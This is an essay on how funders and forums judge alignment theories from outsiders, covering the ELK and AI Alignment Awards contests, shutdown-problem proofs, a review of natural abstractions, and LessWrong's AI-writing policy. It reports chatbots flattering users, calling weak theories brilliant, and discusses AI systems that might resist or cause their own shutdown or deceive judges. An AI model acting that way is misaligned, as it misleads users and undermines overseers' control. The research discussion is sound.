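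Early entrants may have had an easier time. Eight of the first 25 people the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated shared $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Later entrants also had to address any counterexamples ARC had posted since. ARC admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest and that it had surely made mistakes it had no time to correct. It warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

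The contest also didn't solve ELK. About a year later, a LessWrong moderator knew of no entry that anyone had considered both new and extremely promising.

### Two contests with looser questions

Christiano had paid for an earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, which accepted almost any technical, philosophical or strategic idea about alignment. The AI Alignment Awards of 2023, funded by Open Philanthropy, were between the two contests in scope, because they named two problems but let entrants contribute to them in many ways.

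| Contest | What entrants had to address | Entries | Awards | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, four rounds (2017–2018) | Anything about alignment | About 100 | 17 prizes | $60,000 |
| ELK prize (2022) | One training problem with listed counterexamples | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards (2023) | Two named problems | 118 | 7 final prizes, plus honourable mentions | About $66,000 |

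The first round of the AI Alignment Prize drew more than 40 entries. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, named six winners. Two worked at MIRI, two at another research institute, and two had no affiliation. The judges gave $2,000 to John Maxwell, one of the unaffiliated winners, because they found the philosophical ideas in his proposal intriguing, although they weren't fans of the proposal overall. He later won a prize in the ELK contest.

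The number of entries then fell. The second round had 37 entries, the third had 12 participants (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), and the fourth had 10 entries. Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the contest in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019). Some readers said in the comments that the winning entries had discouraged them, because they saw polished work, mostly by people who would have done it anyway. One commenter said that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had financial support that left them free to. A third-round winner replied that they had developed their idea in five to ten spare hours a week while researching molecule design and finishing coursework.

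Alex Turner shared first place in the fourth round and won $7,500 for his work on penalising an AI system's impact, a few months before LTFF gave him his first grant.

One organiser wrote to many of the entrants and found that the same reply suited most of them. In *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*, the organiser compares alignment to building a bridge across a river. The builders understand the materials on their own bank, such as mathematics and computer science. On the far bank they can see empathy, respect, desire and the like, which would be very useful for the bridge, but nobody knows how these work inside. Entrants kept designing bridges that used materials from the far bank. Training a neural network to imitate human values doesn't remove the difficulty, because the imitation could pass many tests and still behave well for the wrong reasons.

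The organiser suggested telling future entrants to advance understanding "by one inch" instead of trying to solve all of alignment at once. A commenter whose own design the organiser had criticised disagreed, arguing that software architects start with vague components and specify them later, so it isn't interesting to object at an early stage that a component is unspecified. The commenter also argued that reducing an impossible-looking problem to several very hard ones is progress. The organiser thought alignment was more like fundamental science, where researchers have to understand each step before the next.

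A fund manager can use both views when reading a grand theory. If the theory needs a module that "understands human values", the manager can ask why building that module should be easier than solving alignment. A good answer would support the commenter's case. If the applicant has no answer, the theory has only restated the alignment problem in other words.

The AI Alignment Awards covered goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, and the shutdown problem of designing a system that lets people turn it off but otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* describes people new to alignment research as the contest's main target audience. An early version of the rules gave a quarter of the marks for understanding the problem, half for explaining how the proposal helped, and a quarter for stating its limitations.

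The organisers had advertised prizes of up to $100,000 for exceptional work, but the seven final prizes ranged from $5,000 to $16,000. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a proposal that John Wentworth, one of the judges, didn't think was particularly promising. Wentworth noted that Ruthenis recognised this too, but praised the proposal for showing an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. The contest was aimed at newcomers, but some awards went to people already known in the field. Ruthenis had already won a prize in the ELK contest, and *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) lists Daniel Eth, who was or would become an LTFF fund manager, among the honourable mentions.

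### What a precise problem does for an unknown entrant

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a short proof about the shutdown problem. He showed that no AI system can have both of two properties people might want unless its preferences are circular.

Under the first property, if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the system should prefer the one with the higher expected value for its goals. The second is meant to stop the system from accepting worse results to influence whether people shut it down. If one action gives better results than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the system should prefer that action, however likely each makes shutdown.

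Snyder's proof uses a choice between four actions. The numbers below are invented, but they produce the same kind of circle.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 10% | 4 | 6 | 5.8 |
| C | 90% | 3 | 5 | 3.2 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |

By the first property, the system prefers A to B and C to D. By the second, it prefers B to C, because 4 is more than 3 and 6 is more than 5. It also prefers D to A, because 1 is more than 0 and 11 is more than 10. So it prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A.

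Anyone can check these comparisons in five minutes without knowing who Snyder is, what he has read or how he responds to criticism. Nate Soares, who judged the entry, expected the result to be useful for analysing other people's proposals. A manager can ask anyone who claims to have solved the shutdown problem which of the two properties their system gives up, and why that is acceptable.

Elliott Thornley, who won the largest prize, answered a question of this kind about his own proposal. He proved two theorems showing that, under certain conditions, the more useful a system is, the more often it will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. He then gave up one of the conditions, the requirement that the system can always rank two options or count them as exactly equal. People often don't meet this requirement. Someone who can't choose between a job in London and one in Paris may still be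 unable to choose after the Paris employer adds £10 to the salary. Thornley proposed training systems to lack a preference in this way between outcomes that differ in when shutdown happens, and gave several reasons why the training might not work.

A precise problem also makes feedback easier to give. In the ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited entrants to send rough outlines and promised to reply, if it had time, with a verdict such as "This qualifies" or a note that it couldn't easily understand the proposal. Very few rejected LTFF applicants got even that much. ARC could also answer many entrants at once, since one counterexample applied to every proposal of the same type.

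A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, who called their own idea stupid, suggested training the reporter with a series of increasingly perceptive judges. The trainers would start with a judge that is easy to fool, punish the reporter if it learned to fool that judge, and move on to a slightly better one, until the reporter learned never to deceive anyone. ARC's results post includes an objection that applies to ideas like this. The reporter might learn to satisfy a judge somewhat better than any used in training, and that judge might still miss some kinds of tampering. The commenter could learn what was wrong with the idea without getting an expert to read a long document.

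An alignment researcher suggested using the ELK problem as a test of ability. Someone who had already thought a lot about alignment and came up with a decent proposal in two to eight hours might make a good researcher, though the researcher stressed that failing to do so proved nothing. Nobody has published evidence on how well performance in the contest predicted later work, so the suggestion rests on one expert's impression. A small funder could still give a grand theorist a problem like this at little cost, especially if the theory is supposed to solve it.

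### Theories that reject the question

The same precision excludes people who think the question is wrong, even if they are right about how to make real systems safer. One ELK entrant proposed rewarding the AI system for thinking in concepts that people share, so no translation would be needed. A commenter replied that the best predictor might be one that people can't understand, and a developer who insisted on shared concepts would then lose out to competitors who didn't. The commenter added that the idea might work in practice if the loss was small and developers cooperated, but ARC wasn't looking for a solution of that form.

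Someone else argued that part of ELK is impossible, because some facts can't be verified with any sensor that people could build and understand. The rules let entrants challenge ARC's assumptions. They could argue that some of the listed features were impossible or contradicted each other, instead of handling them all. They could also submit a new counterexample that defeated a whole class of methods, including their own. But entrants had no obvious way to win by arguing that no AI system could ever be safe, or that alignment is really a political problem.

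In the discussion under *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, a researcher who had worked on corrigibility claimed that published papers had already solved most of the technical side of the problem, some with mathematical proofs. The remaining task, the researcher said, was to force careless or profit-seeking companies to use the solutions. The researcher listed the papers so readers could check the claim, but the contest had no prize for showing that the problem was mostly solved. The organisers and judges evidently considered it open.

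The researcher also doubted that the panel was balanced. Two of the judges, Soares and Wentworth, were known for thinking that alignment needs a scientific revolution, so they might rate less radical proposals poorly. Other commenters, including Sam Bowman, worried about how the panel would look to machine-learning researchers. One commenter had skimmed the four judges' records and found only one first-author paper at a leading conference among them. The organisers answered that few people had thought seriously about these two problems, and that they had chosen judges who could evaluate the entries.

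This was a reasonable defence for a contest about two specialised problems, but an unconventional theorist has little protection if everyone qualified to judge the work belongs to the same small group. In a looser contest, judges have to decide what counts as progress, so their own views matter even more. With ELK, an entrant could at least see which counterexample ARC had used and argue that it failed.

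A funder that receives a theory rejecting the standard question can ask the author to name the assumption they reject and give a small example where dropping it changes the answer. Snyder's four actions are about the right size for such an example. An author who believes safety is impossible could describe a toy system and prove it can't be made safe. Readers could then argue about whether real systems resemble it.

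### Natural abstractions: a theory that specialists took apart

Contests mostly judged short entries, but longer theories need longer criticism. One of the fullest examples concerns the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many learning systems will arrive at similar concepts. In 2021, LTFF paid John Wentworth to test it. Two years later, Jenner, Lang and Chan published a detailed review, *Natural Abstractions*.

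Much of their work was separating claims that Wentworth had spread over many posts. Besides the hypothesis itself, they identified a proposed mathematical description of what a natural abstraction is, which they called the redundant information hypothesis. It says, roughly, that an abstraction is information that many parts of the world carry at once. In the exact version for two variables X and Y, a third variable Λ is redundant if

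P(Λ | X, Y) = P(Λ | X) = P(Λ | Y).

An observer can learn as much about Λ from X alone, or from Y alone, as from both together. For example, suppose X is the positions of the atoms in the left half of a chair, and Y is the positions of those in the right half. An observer can work out where the chair is from either half, so the chair's location is redundant, while the exact vibration of one atom is not.

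This was specific enough for other people to work on mathematically. Wentworth had sketched proofs of his main theorems. Chan wrote a formal proof of one, the telephone theorem, and Lang wrote a formal proof of another. The telephone theorem concerns information that passes along a chain, as in the children's game of telephone. In an endless chain, the only information that survives is what gets passed on perfectly, or almost perfectly, from some point onwards.

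The reviewers objected that such theorems describe infinite limits, while real abstractions occur in finite systems. Suppose each person in a chain repeats a yes or no wrongly 1 per cent of the time. The answer is still right 91 per cent of the time after ten repetitions and 57 per cent after a hundred, which is little better than guessing. After endless repetitions, nothing remains of the original message. A theorem about the endless chain doesn't show what survives ten steps, and people form most of their concepts from chains of ordinary length.

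Wentworth agreed completely, and said he had spent much of the previous two months on this problem. One reviewer answered that Wentworth's earlier posts had given the impression that much of the theory was already finished. Wentworth conceded that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected when he wrote most of those posts.

A second objection was that the definition depends on how we describe the world. If a physicist describes the chair by its centre of mass and each atom's distance and direction from that centre, only one variable records where the chair is. The location is no longer redundant, though nothing about the chair has changed. Wentworth answered that physical laws act locally, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into variables. He thought any remaining differences wouldn't matter. The reviewer was sceptical because describing particles by their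 centre of mass seemed reasonable. The reviewer also didn't see how to make the argument work even for purely local changes. They left this disagreement unresolved.

The reviewers also found that several important claims had no theoretical support. Wentworth basically agreed, and said he had been "a bit overexcited" when he made one of them. He had assumed that the information surviving in his theorems would normally fit into a short summary, because that is common in physics. He now thought that assumption was arguably untrue in general.

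Wentworth conceded less on method. The reviewers worried that nobody had run a major experiment on the hypothesis almost two years after he announced the project, though testing it had been the original motivation. Wentworth had tried some fairly simple checks on small neural networks the previous summer. He said he ran experiments only when they would help him find the right answer, and added formal detail only when he thought it was the right detail. He thought academics spend too much effort making their work hard to attack. One reviewer partly agreed, and admitted doing some things in past papers only to make them defensible, but thought more precision would get Wentworth to true and useful results faster. The reviewer feared that people can think about important problems for years without producing anything others can use.

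Some of Wentworth's answers would be hard for a funder to assess. He said that people wouldn't see why abstraction matters for understanding goals and agency until they had repeatedly tried and failed to solve such problems themselves. He also said he had much evidence that he couldn't easily show to others. Both statements may be true, but someone with a worthless theory could say the same. His concessions are better evidence, because in each he named a particular claim and said what was wrong with it.

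Other readers added their own criticism. One researcher who had studied Wentworth's work the year before credited him with good intuitions and a plan for solving the whole problem, but found his technical ideas oversold and underwhelming. A commenter wanted more use of learning theory, since a claim about what all minds learn should account for what they can learn with limited data and computing power. A physicist recognised the problem of choosing variables from research on quantum mechanics, and said several physicists were trying to use locality to solve it, much as Wentworth hoped to. The physicist might not have spotted the connection without the review, which named the redundant information hypothesis and set out the objection in a separate section.

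The theory, or at least the research on it, did change. Later posts by people working on it give definitions that explicitly allow for error. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, for example, is about variables that contain only approximately the same information. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood describes working with Jeremy Gillen on a question that arose from Gillen's comment on that post. They were still trying to prove that a certain kind of abstraction involving chance always has a counterpart without chance that is almost as good. So people who hadn't invented the theory could find a gap in it and try to fill it.

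Criticism did less to settle the main hypothesis. A fellow in an LTFF-funded programme rejected it in *Abstractions are not Natural*. In a related discussion, a critic asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis if its defenders didn't accept examples of systems that had failed to arrive at the same concepts. The critic suggested dropping the name for a while and arguing directly about what people thought was true of the world. A theory can contain exact theorems and still have a central claim that is hard to refute. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full time.

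The three reviewers, all capable researchers, read years of Wentworth's posts, organised them into claims and wrote out proofs that he had only sketched. They didn't say how many hours this took, but it was probably far more than a small fund could give any application. Wentworth was already well known in the field when he got this attention. One of the reviewers later stood by the criticisms but was unsure whether the review had been particularly useful or influential.

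Posing a precise open question is a cheaper way to get help from strangers. In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, researchers working on natural abstractions offered a public reward for settling whether a particular kind of redundant variable always exists. In August 2025 they halved the reward to $500 because they had done the work for the other half themselves. Anyone who could prove the rest could claim the money without a reputation or a theory of alignment.

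## Forum moderation and theories written with AI

Few theories get months of attention, as natural abstractions did. LessWrong's moderators see strangers' theories every day and usually give each a few minutes. In spring 2025, one moderator commented under *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) that the site was receiving four or five posts a day written by large language models (LLMs). That is about twice the rate at which LTFF received applications of all kinds in 2022 and early 2023. The moderator didn't say how many were about alignment.

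### How LessWrong reviews a first post

A moderator reads every new user's first post or comment before it appears on the site. The moderators used to let many weak posts through and leave other users to vote them down, but this wasted readers' time, and the posts still turned up in searches. Rejecting posts privately would have hidden any mistakes the moderators made. In *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023), the moderators announced that they would reject more first posts and put them on a public page, usually with a reason.

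The moderators pick reasons from a standard list and often add their own comments. The list includes ignoring earlier discussion, muddled reasoning, and an opening that doesn't make the main point clear. They hold posts about AI to a higher standard, and look for good reasoning, a new and interesting point, new evidence, or a contribution to an existing discussion. An author who disagrees with a decision can message the moderators, raise it in a monthly discussion thread, or write a post about how the moderators run the site.

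No funder described so far publishes its rejected applications the way LessWrong publishes its rejected posts. Anyone can search LessWrong's list for good theories that the moderators missed, but this check works only if people read the posts. One user who looked at the list soon after its launch said it hurt their eyes, and respected the moderators more afterwards. A quick browse like that would catch the moderators' obvious mistakes but probably not a sound theory that was badly explained.

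Newcomers do better with something short. One moderator asked authors to state in about three sentences who a post is for and what its core point is. A rejection notice used for AI posts recommends a brief piece on the author's strongest argument instead of a comprehensive essay, because the moderators get too many AI essays every day to review them all thoroughly.

This advice is awkward for someone with a grand theory, which tries to cover everything at once. But a sound theory should contain at least one claim that makes sense on its own, such as a counterexample to a well-known proposal. Posting that claim first gives moderators and funders something they can check in an hour.

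In April 2023 a moderator wrote that the right standard depends on how many new people are arriving. The invented example of the 200 theories supports the same conclusion, since more worthless submissions make a stricter test worthwhile. Whether a post is accepted might therefore depend on how many newcomers there are that month.

### A complaint of gatekeeping

One rejected author had proposed a way to measure alignment, with life as its starting point. By the author's account, the first feedback was that the post was too simple, and after the author added detail, the next was that it was too complex. The author simplified it. A moderator then said they had a policy of not reading the post closely enough to decide, and didn't expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The author tried again in an open discussion thread and was banned.

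In a public complaint, the author accused LessWrong of gatekeeping and of being an echo chamber, and wondered how many other newcomers the site had turned away in the same way. The author conceded that the theory might be completely wrong, and asked critics to explain why if it was.

A reader of the complaint looked at the rejected post and said its ideas were scattered and very hard to follow. The author thanked the reader, agreed that the post could be better ordered and include less background, and said that feedback like this would have led to a simpler version.

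We have only the author's account of the dealings with the moderators. If that account is accurate, the rejection shows that the post was hard to read, but it isn't evidence about whether the measure would work. The author revised the post twice when asked, which counts against calling them unresponsive. But both revisions concerned the amount of detail, and nobody had yet objected to the theory itself.

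The moderators defend their policy mainly by citing lack of time. The moderator Raemon wrote under the 2025 policy that a piece also has to be *reliably* true, without taking much of the moderators' attention. If people could submit AI-written text without adding much to it, he expected the moderators to spend extra time every day on posts they would mostly reject. He guessed that allowing such text would do more good than harm only if it matched the top half, or even the top quarter, of what LessWrong's users write.

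### Rules for text written with AI

LessWrong's 2025 policy let established users write with AI if they added significant value, checked everything and vouched for the result. As a rough guide, they had to spend at least one minute per 50 words, which comes to two hours for a 6,000-word theory. According to a note on the policy, first-time writers could not use any AI-written text.

The moderators replaced most of these rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026). Authors must now put any text that a model wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block that names the model, even if they revised the text afterwards. They can still use models for research and light editing without a label. Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, including those by established users. Moderators are unlikely to approve a newcomer's post that is mostly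 labelled AI text.

The moderators reason that a post is a kind of testimony. Readers want to know what its author believes and why. An author who is asked about a confident claim may have to admit that a model wrote the sentence and that they aren't so sure of it. Fund managers have the same problem because they are judging a person's ability to develop a theory as well as the document.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rule treated very different uses of AI alike. He often dictates a rough draft, has a model tidy it up in his style, then edits the result. He thought the rule would have required him to label several of his widely read posts. The moderators answered that those posts were fine and that their detector had given them the lowest possible score. Nanda then suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as if they had written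 it themselves. Oliver Habryka, who also helps run LessWrong, said he didn't trust people to judge this correctly and that even some respected users had got it wrong.

One user's experience supports Habryka. The user had dictated most of a long series of posts, had a model clean up the transcripts, and saw nothing wrong with the result. On rereading them later, the user found the transcripts "basically useless" and started rewriting everything by hand. (The user mostly blamed the original dictation, which had left too much out.)

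The rule also affects people whose ideas are their own. A non-native speaker commented on the 2025 policy that they needed a model to check grammar and technical terms, and couldn't guarantee the result wouldn't look AI-written. A moderator replied that it was sad to lose a tool that helped people communicate, but an exception would be unworkable because the moderators would have to investigate who qualified. Another non-native speaker disagreed with the complaint, saying an author can risk a few grammatical errors or ask a person to read the draft.

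Detectors make mistakes too. One newcomer said that two commercial detectors had rated three of his papers 55, 60 and 70 per cent likely to be AI-generated, though he had written them without AI. He suspected his formal, structured style was the cause. If so, detectors may be most likely to misjudge careful writers. A critic of the 2026 policy cited a study in which one detector gave human-written essays of 350 to 800 words an average 14.75 per cent probability of being AI-generated. The share of those essays it would have rejected is a separate figure, which depends on the threshold moderators set. LessWrong's policy doesn't include an error rate for its own system.

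Another critic searched LessWrong's public list of rejected posts in early 2026 and found about 12 that moderators had personally rejected for AI writing in six months. LessWrong had accepted 507 posts in February alone, so the critic thought it had room to accept more AI-written work in the hope of finding something valuable. But the 12 exclude automatic rejections, which the critic said were the vast majority, so the count doesn't show how many more posts the site would have had to accept.

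The same critic argued that someone who produces good alignment research with AI shouldn't have to overcome a label that puts readers off. A moderator replied that models couldn't yet do such research, at least not so easily that most of the work would be an expert checking the result. An expert who had checked it could also write it up or vouch for it. An outsider has no reputation to vouch with, so they will probably lose more readers because of the label than a well-known researcher would.

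Other sites have chosen differently. The Effective Altruism Forum decided to require authors to disclose their use of AI and to make weak posts less visible, but to let readers choose what to read. SocArXiv, an archive of social science papers, was much stricter for a time. It stopped accepting most papers on AI topics in November 2025 to relieve its moderators while it wrote a policy, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). For about three months it turned away work that included new AI models and theories about the future of AI, regardless of who wrote it or how good it was. It made case-by-case exceptions for some empirical research on AI in society, but theoretical papers could not qualify.

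### Checks for an AI-assisted breakthrough

In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a researcher who writes as eggsyntax cautioned people who believed they had made a major discovery with a chatbot's help that they might be wrong. The post was a companion to *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, which was written for people who thought a chatbot had become conscious.

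In the typical case, the author has had a long conversation with a model, which told the author that the theory is an important discovery. The model may also have called the author brilliant, or said that the author's doubts show the theory is right. It may have written code or equations for the theory. The theory is often about physics, mathematics, AI or consciousness, and combines several fields using new terms and words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent". The author hasn't published peer-reviewed work in the area.

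The last of these is the most worrying, because it turns a reason for caution into a reason for confidence. The others also apply to plenty of sound work. Wentworth's theory of abstraction combines several fields and has its own vocabulary, and most outsiders haven't published in the field they are trying to enter.

The post's first check takes a few minutes. The theory's author decides how much weight to give a model's answer, then gives the theory to a leading model that has never discussed it, with memory and personalisation turned off. Using the suggested prompt, the author asks how valid and new the work is and whether the mathematics is right. The author also mentions that some people do interesting research with AI while others have only been fooled into thinking they do, and asks which applies here. The author does not say the work is their own, because models tend to reassure authors.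 The post also warns against taking a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which will probably persuade the author to dismiss the criticism.

Next, the author states a specific, quantitative hypothesis and designs an experiment that would disprove it if it is false. Before running the experiment, they publicly record what the theory predicts and how they will analyse the data, so that they can't choose a favourable interpretation afterwards. They should wait until after these steps to write the shortest version they can and ask researchers for comments.

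The commenter Charlie Steiner thought the section on experiments was the weakest part. He noted that scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build instruments, and find simpler theories that make the same predictions as existing ones, and that some propose an experiment and leave others to run it. He worried that readers would see the requirements as a way to win the argument against them. He agreed that an outsider who met the requirements would persuade many sceptics, but he preferred to ask whether the author knew the current state of the field and had worked hard to make the idea useful to other scientists.

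eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the stricter version. People who had been fooled would assume that any exception applied to them, so mentioning exceptions would do more harm than good. Many of the theories eggsyntax had in mind were vague descriptions that could not make any definite prediction, and others had more basic faults, such as adding together quantities measured in different units. eggsyntax asked for suggestions on how to avoid discouraging valid work without offering everyone else an excuse.

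The strict version of the rule would exclude most conceptual alignment research. Snyder's proof about shutdown has no experiment behind it, and it would have been hard to produce one for Kosoy's mathematical programme when LTFF funded it. A footnote in the post exempts pure mathematics but not arguments about what a theorem means for real machines. An author can apply a strict rule to their own work and lose only some time, but a fund manager who used it to reject applications would turn down good theories. Steiner's questions therefore suit a manager better.

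Another commenter said that passing the checks wouldn't make a theory worth reading. "There are 20 people in this classroom" may be new, precise and easy to test, but no scientist needs to know it. A conference paper reviewer added that they often see correct but uninteresting results. eggsyntax left importance out because it is harder to judge objectively, but a fund manager can't ignore it. LTFF's managers said they rejected many projects because the work wouldn't have mattered much even if it had succeeded.

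### The reader who nearly stopped

One anonymous reader came across eggsyntax's post while working on a theory with a model's help. The reader saw an "eerie overlap" between the project and the post's list of typical features, and felt crushed. But the theory was in the tradition of cybernetics, an older science of control and feedback in animals and machines, and the reader believed the model had only helped to organise the reasoning. The reader half decided the warning didn't apply, and carried on with a constant sense of dread.

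None of the experts the reader wrote to replied, perhaps because they were getting too many similar messages. The reader didn't want to post the ideas publicly in case they were good, and eventually decided to write a paper for peer review, where experts would have to make an honest attempt to assess it. The reader concluded that people with sensible ideas might be discouraged from pursuing them. Even so, the reader wouldn't have added an exception to the post, because the people who most need the warning are least likely to listen to it.

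This is weak evidence that the checklist causes false rejections, because we don't know whether the theory is any good and its author didn't give it up. But it shows how a false rejection could happen before any funder is involved. If a discouraged author never applies, the theory won't appear in a fund's records or on LessWrong's public list, so an audit of rejected work would miss it.

### Which signs AI has weakened

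A sign of quality helps only if good theories have it more often than bad ones. Many of the old signs worked because they took effort or training to produce. One LessWrong user called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work" that language models greatly reduce or even destroy.

| Sign | What a model can supply | What a manager can check instead |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | A competent survey of the field | Whether the cited passages support the theory |
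| Notation | Correct standard mathematics, neatly typeset | The step from the mathematics to real AI systems |
| Polished prose | Fluent text of any length | Whether the author can explain the main claim unaided |
| Replies to critics | A polite answer to every objection | What the author changed in the theory |
| Working code | A program that runs | Whether the result would differ if the theory were false |

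The best evidence on prose is still the study of preprints by Kusumegi, de Vaan and colleagues. It found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers without traces of AI writing, but a lower chance in papers with them. Polish was therefore a mild warning sign in the AI-assisted papers, perhaps because authors with weak results relied on it most.

A manager shouldn't start preferring clumsy prose. The reversal was an average across many papers, and some people with good results use AI to improve their English. Anyone who learned that managers liked rough writing could ask a model to produce it.

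Moderators have relied on AI style as a sign of low effort. In spring 2025, one said that style cues were very helpful when he had only a few minutes for each new user, but that AI text had become much harder to recognise in the previous month or two. He didn't expect the method to work for many more months. Commenting on the same policy, a user described posting an AI-generated critique of the natural abstraction hypothesis as an experiment in March 2023. The critique got some upvotes on the forum, where the hypothesis was well known.

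AI also makes it easy to write at great length. eggsyntax cited the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that a programmer can write something so simple that it obviously has no errors, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. A 100-page theory may have no obvious errors because nobody can keep all of it in mind. A manager can ask for two pages, which take less time to read and make gaps in the argument easier to spot.

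A conversation tests whether the author thought the theory through, which the document no longer does. In a 20-minute call, a manager can pick one confident sentence and ask why the author believes it, what would change their mind, and which earlier idea it replaces. An author who let a model do the thinking will probably struggle, but so may someone who is nervous or speaks little English. The manager could let them answer in writing and then ask a follow-up question. The manager should write down the question and the answer so that colleagues can assess them, which Zhu did not do in 2019.

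### What a machine-checked proof settles

Knowing that someone used AI no longer helps much in judging whether a theory is right. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many included proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A manager who rejected everything written with AI would also have rejected any sound results in those manuscripts.

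eggsyntax had made a similar point a year earlier, when critics mocked the idea that language models could contribute to science at all. An idea is right or wrong because of its content, however the author arrived at it. LessWrong's moderators also allow research done with AI, and their 2026 rules exempt code from labelling. A Lean proof is code, so an author could apparently post one written entirely by a model without a label. If the model also wrote the explanation, that part would need one.

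To use Lean, an author writes the definitions, the assumptions and the theorem in a formal language, then gives a proof. A small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by the rules of logic. If it accepts the proof, a reader no longer needs to search 80 pages for a mistake. The reader should still check that the author hasn't left a step unproved or added an extra axiom (a statement accepted without proof). Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

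A proof that a computer can check is a big advantage for an outsider, because the result doesn't depend on the author's reputation. However, the check doesn't show whether the definitions mean what the author says they mean.

Suppose an author writes U(a) for how good action a would be for the user, and calls a system aligned if it always chooses an action a* such that

U(a*) ≥ U(a) for every available action a.

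The author then proves that any system that maximises U is aligned. Lean would accept the one-line proof, but the theorem doesn't help anyone build such a system, because the author has put the whole alignment problem into the definition of U. Nobody knows how to write down U for a real person, or how to make a trained model maximise it.

A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other. Suppose someone assumes a system with both of Snyder's properties and no circular preferences, and proves that it is safe. Snyder showed that no such system can exist, so even if the proof is valid, they could also prove from the same assumptions that the system is dangerous. A manager can guard against this by asking the author for one example, however small, of a system that meets all the assumptions.

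Assumptions can be consistent and still not describe any real machine. Chan's proof of Wentworth's telephone theorem didn't resolve the objection that the theorem is about infinite chains, and checking the proof by computer wouldn't have resolved it either.

A commenter on eggsyntax's post had once believed they had solved P versus NP. They had found a way to turn a hard problem into an easy one that they could solve quickly. Later they realised that turning the answer back into a solution of the original problem was as hard as solving the original directly. A formal proof about the easy problem would still have been correct. An alignment theorist can make the same mistake by translating "pursues what people intend" into a mathematical condition and never translating the result back.

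Mathematicians have usually agreed on what a famous conjecture says before anyone proves it, so a checked proof settles the matter. Alignment researchers don't agree on a formal statement of their problem, so a checked proof is most useful when it answers a question that other people have already stated precisely, such as the one in the bounty on redundant variables. When a grand theory has its own definitions, the manager should use the time saved by not having to check the proof to read the definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

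### Language models as first readers

If AI has made theories easier to write, it might also make them easier to screen. Several people who discussed eggsyntax's post in 2025 tried using AI to screen their own work.

One commenter used the suggested prompt on an essay they called "crank-flavored", which argued that ageing is largely a side effect of the body's defences against cancer. They gave it to three models:

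| Model | Validity | Novelty | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Valid "to a very large extent" | Limited | Lavish praise |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Moderate to high | Moderate | Mixed |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 | Polite but critical |

Claude's answer included a possible counterexample, the naked mole rat, which rarely gets cancer and lives unusually long. The commenter thought this answer was closest to their own opinion of the essay. Gemini's answer included a letter calling the essay a "masterful execution" of research and explanation, even though the prompt hadn't said whose work it was. eggsyntax had seen similar flattery from Gemini in other cases and planned to stop recommending it.

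In another test, GPT-5 Pro ranked a very long text above several others, including two well-known essays. Someone had used models to generate and repeatedly revise the text, and hadn't read the final version. When the prompt described the task as filtering out spam from cranks, the model judged the same text to be crank work. Anyone who screens applications this way may mostly be measuring how they worded the question, with friendly wording causing false passes and hostile wording false rejections.

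These were informal trials of models that are now more than a year old, on texts whose value nobody had established. They show that flattery happened, but they don't give an error rate. A fund could measure one on its own past applications by submitting each theory twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and counting how often the model's verdict changed. It could also insert known mistakes into sound arguments and count how often the model found them.

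False rejections would be harder to measure, because a fund has few theories that it knows to be valuable. If a model passed all 20 valuable theories in a test, its true rate of false rejection could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Famous theories would make poor test cases, since the model's training data probably includes what experts later said about them.

Before they apply, applicants can test a theory on the same model a fund might use to review it. One commenter recommended that authors ask a model to imitate the researcher they plan to contact, then revise the theory until it addresses the objections. This may improve the theory, or it may only teach the author which wording gets a positive review. Either way, a fund that uses the same model learns less from a positive review.

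Managers can still use a model to find things they then check themselves. One commenter suggested asking for earlier work on the same idea instead of asking whether the idea is new, because models readily call things new. The manager can then look up any paper the model names. A manager can also ask for the strongest objection and send it to the applicant, which may provide the specific criticism that LTFF rarely had time to write. The manager has to understand the objection first, because a model may misread an unfamiliar theory, and an applicant who points out a misreading hasn't ignored criticism.

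Authors may benefit more than funders from a model's feedback. In a comment on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, one user described asking a model what a mainstream alignment researcher might think of a draft. The user said the post was now much better but still unpublished.

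## Studies of how expert reviewers treat unusual proposals

A person still has to decide whether to fund a theory, even with a language model's help. Nobody has run an experiment on people who read grand theories of alignment, but researchers have closely studied reviewers in medicine and other sciences. Their results suggest how far a fund should trust one reader, whether it should ask a specialist, and whether its readers should compare scores.

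### How much depends on who reads the proposal

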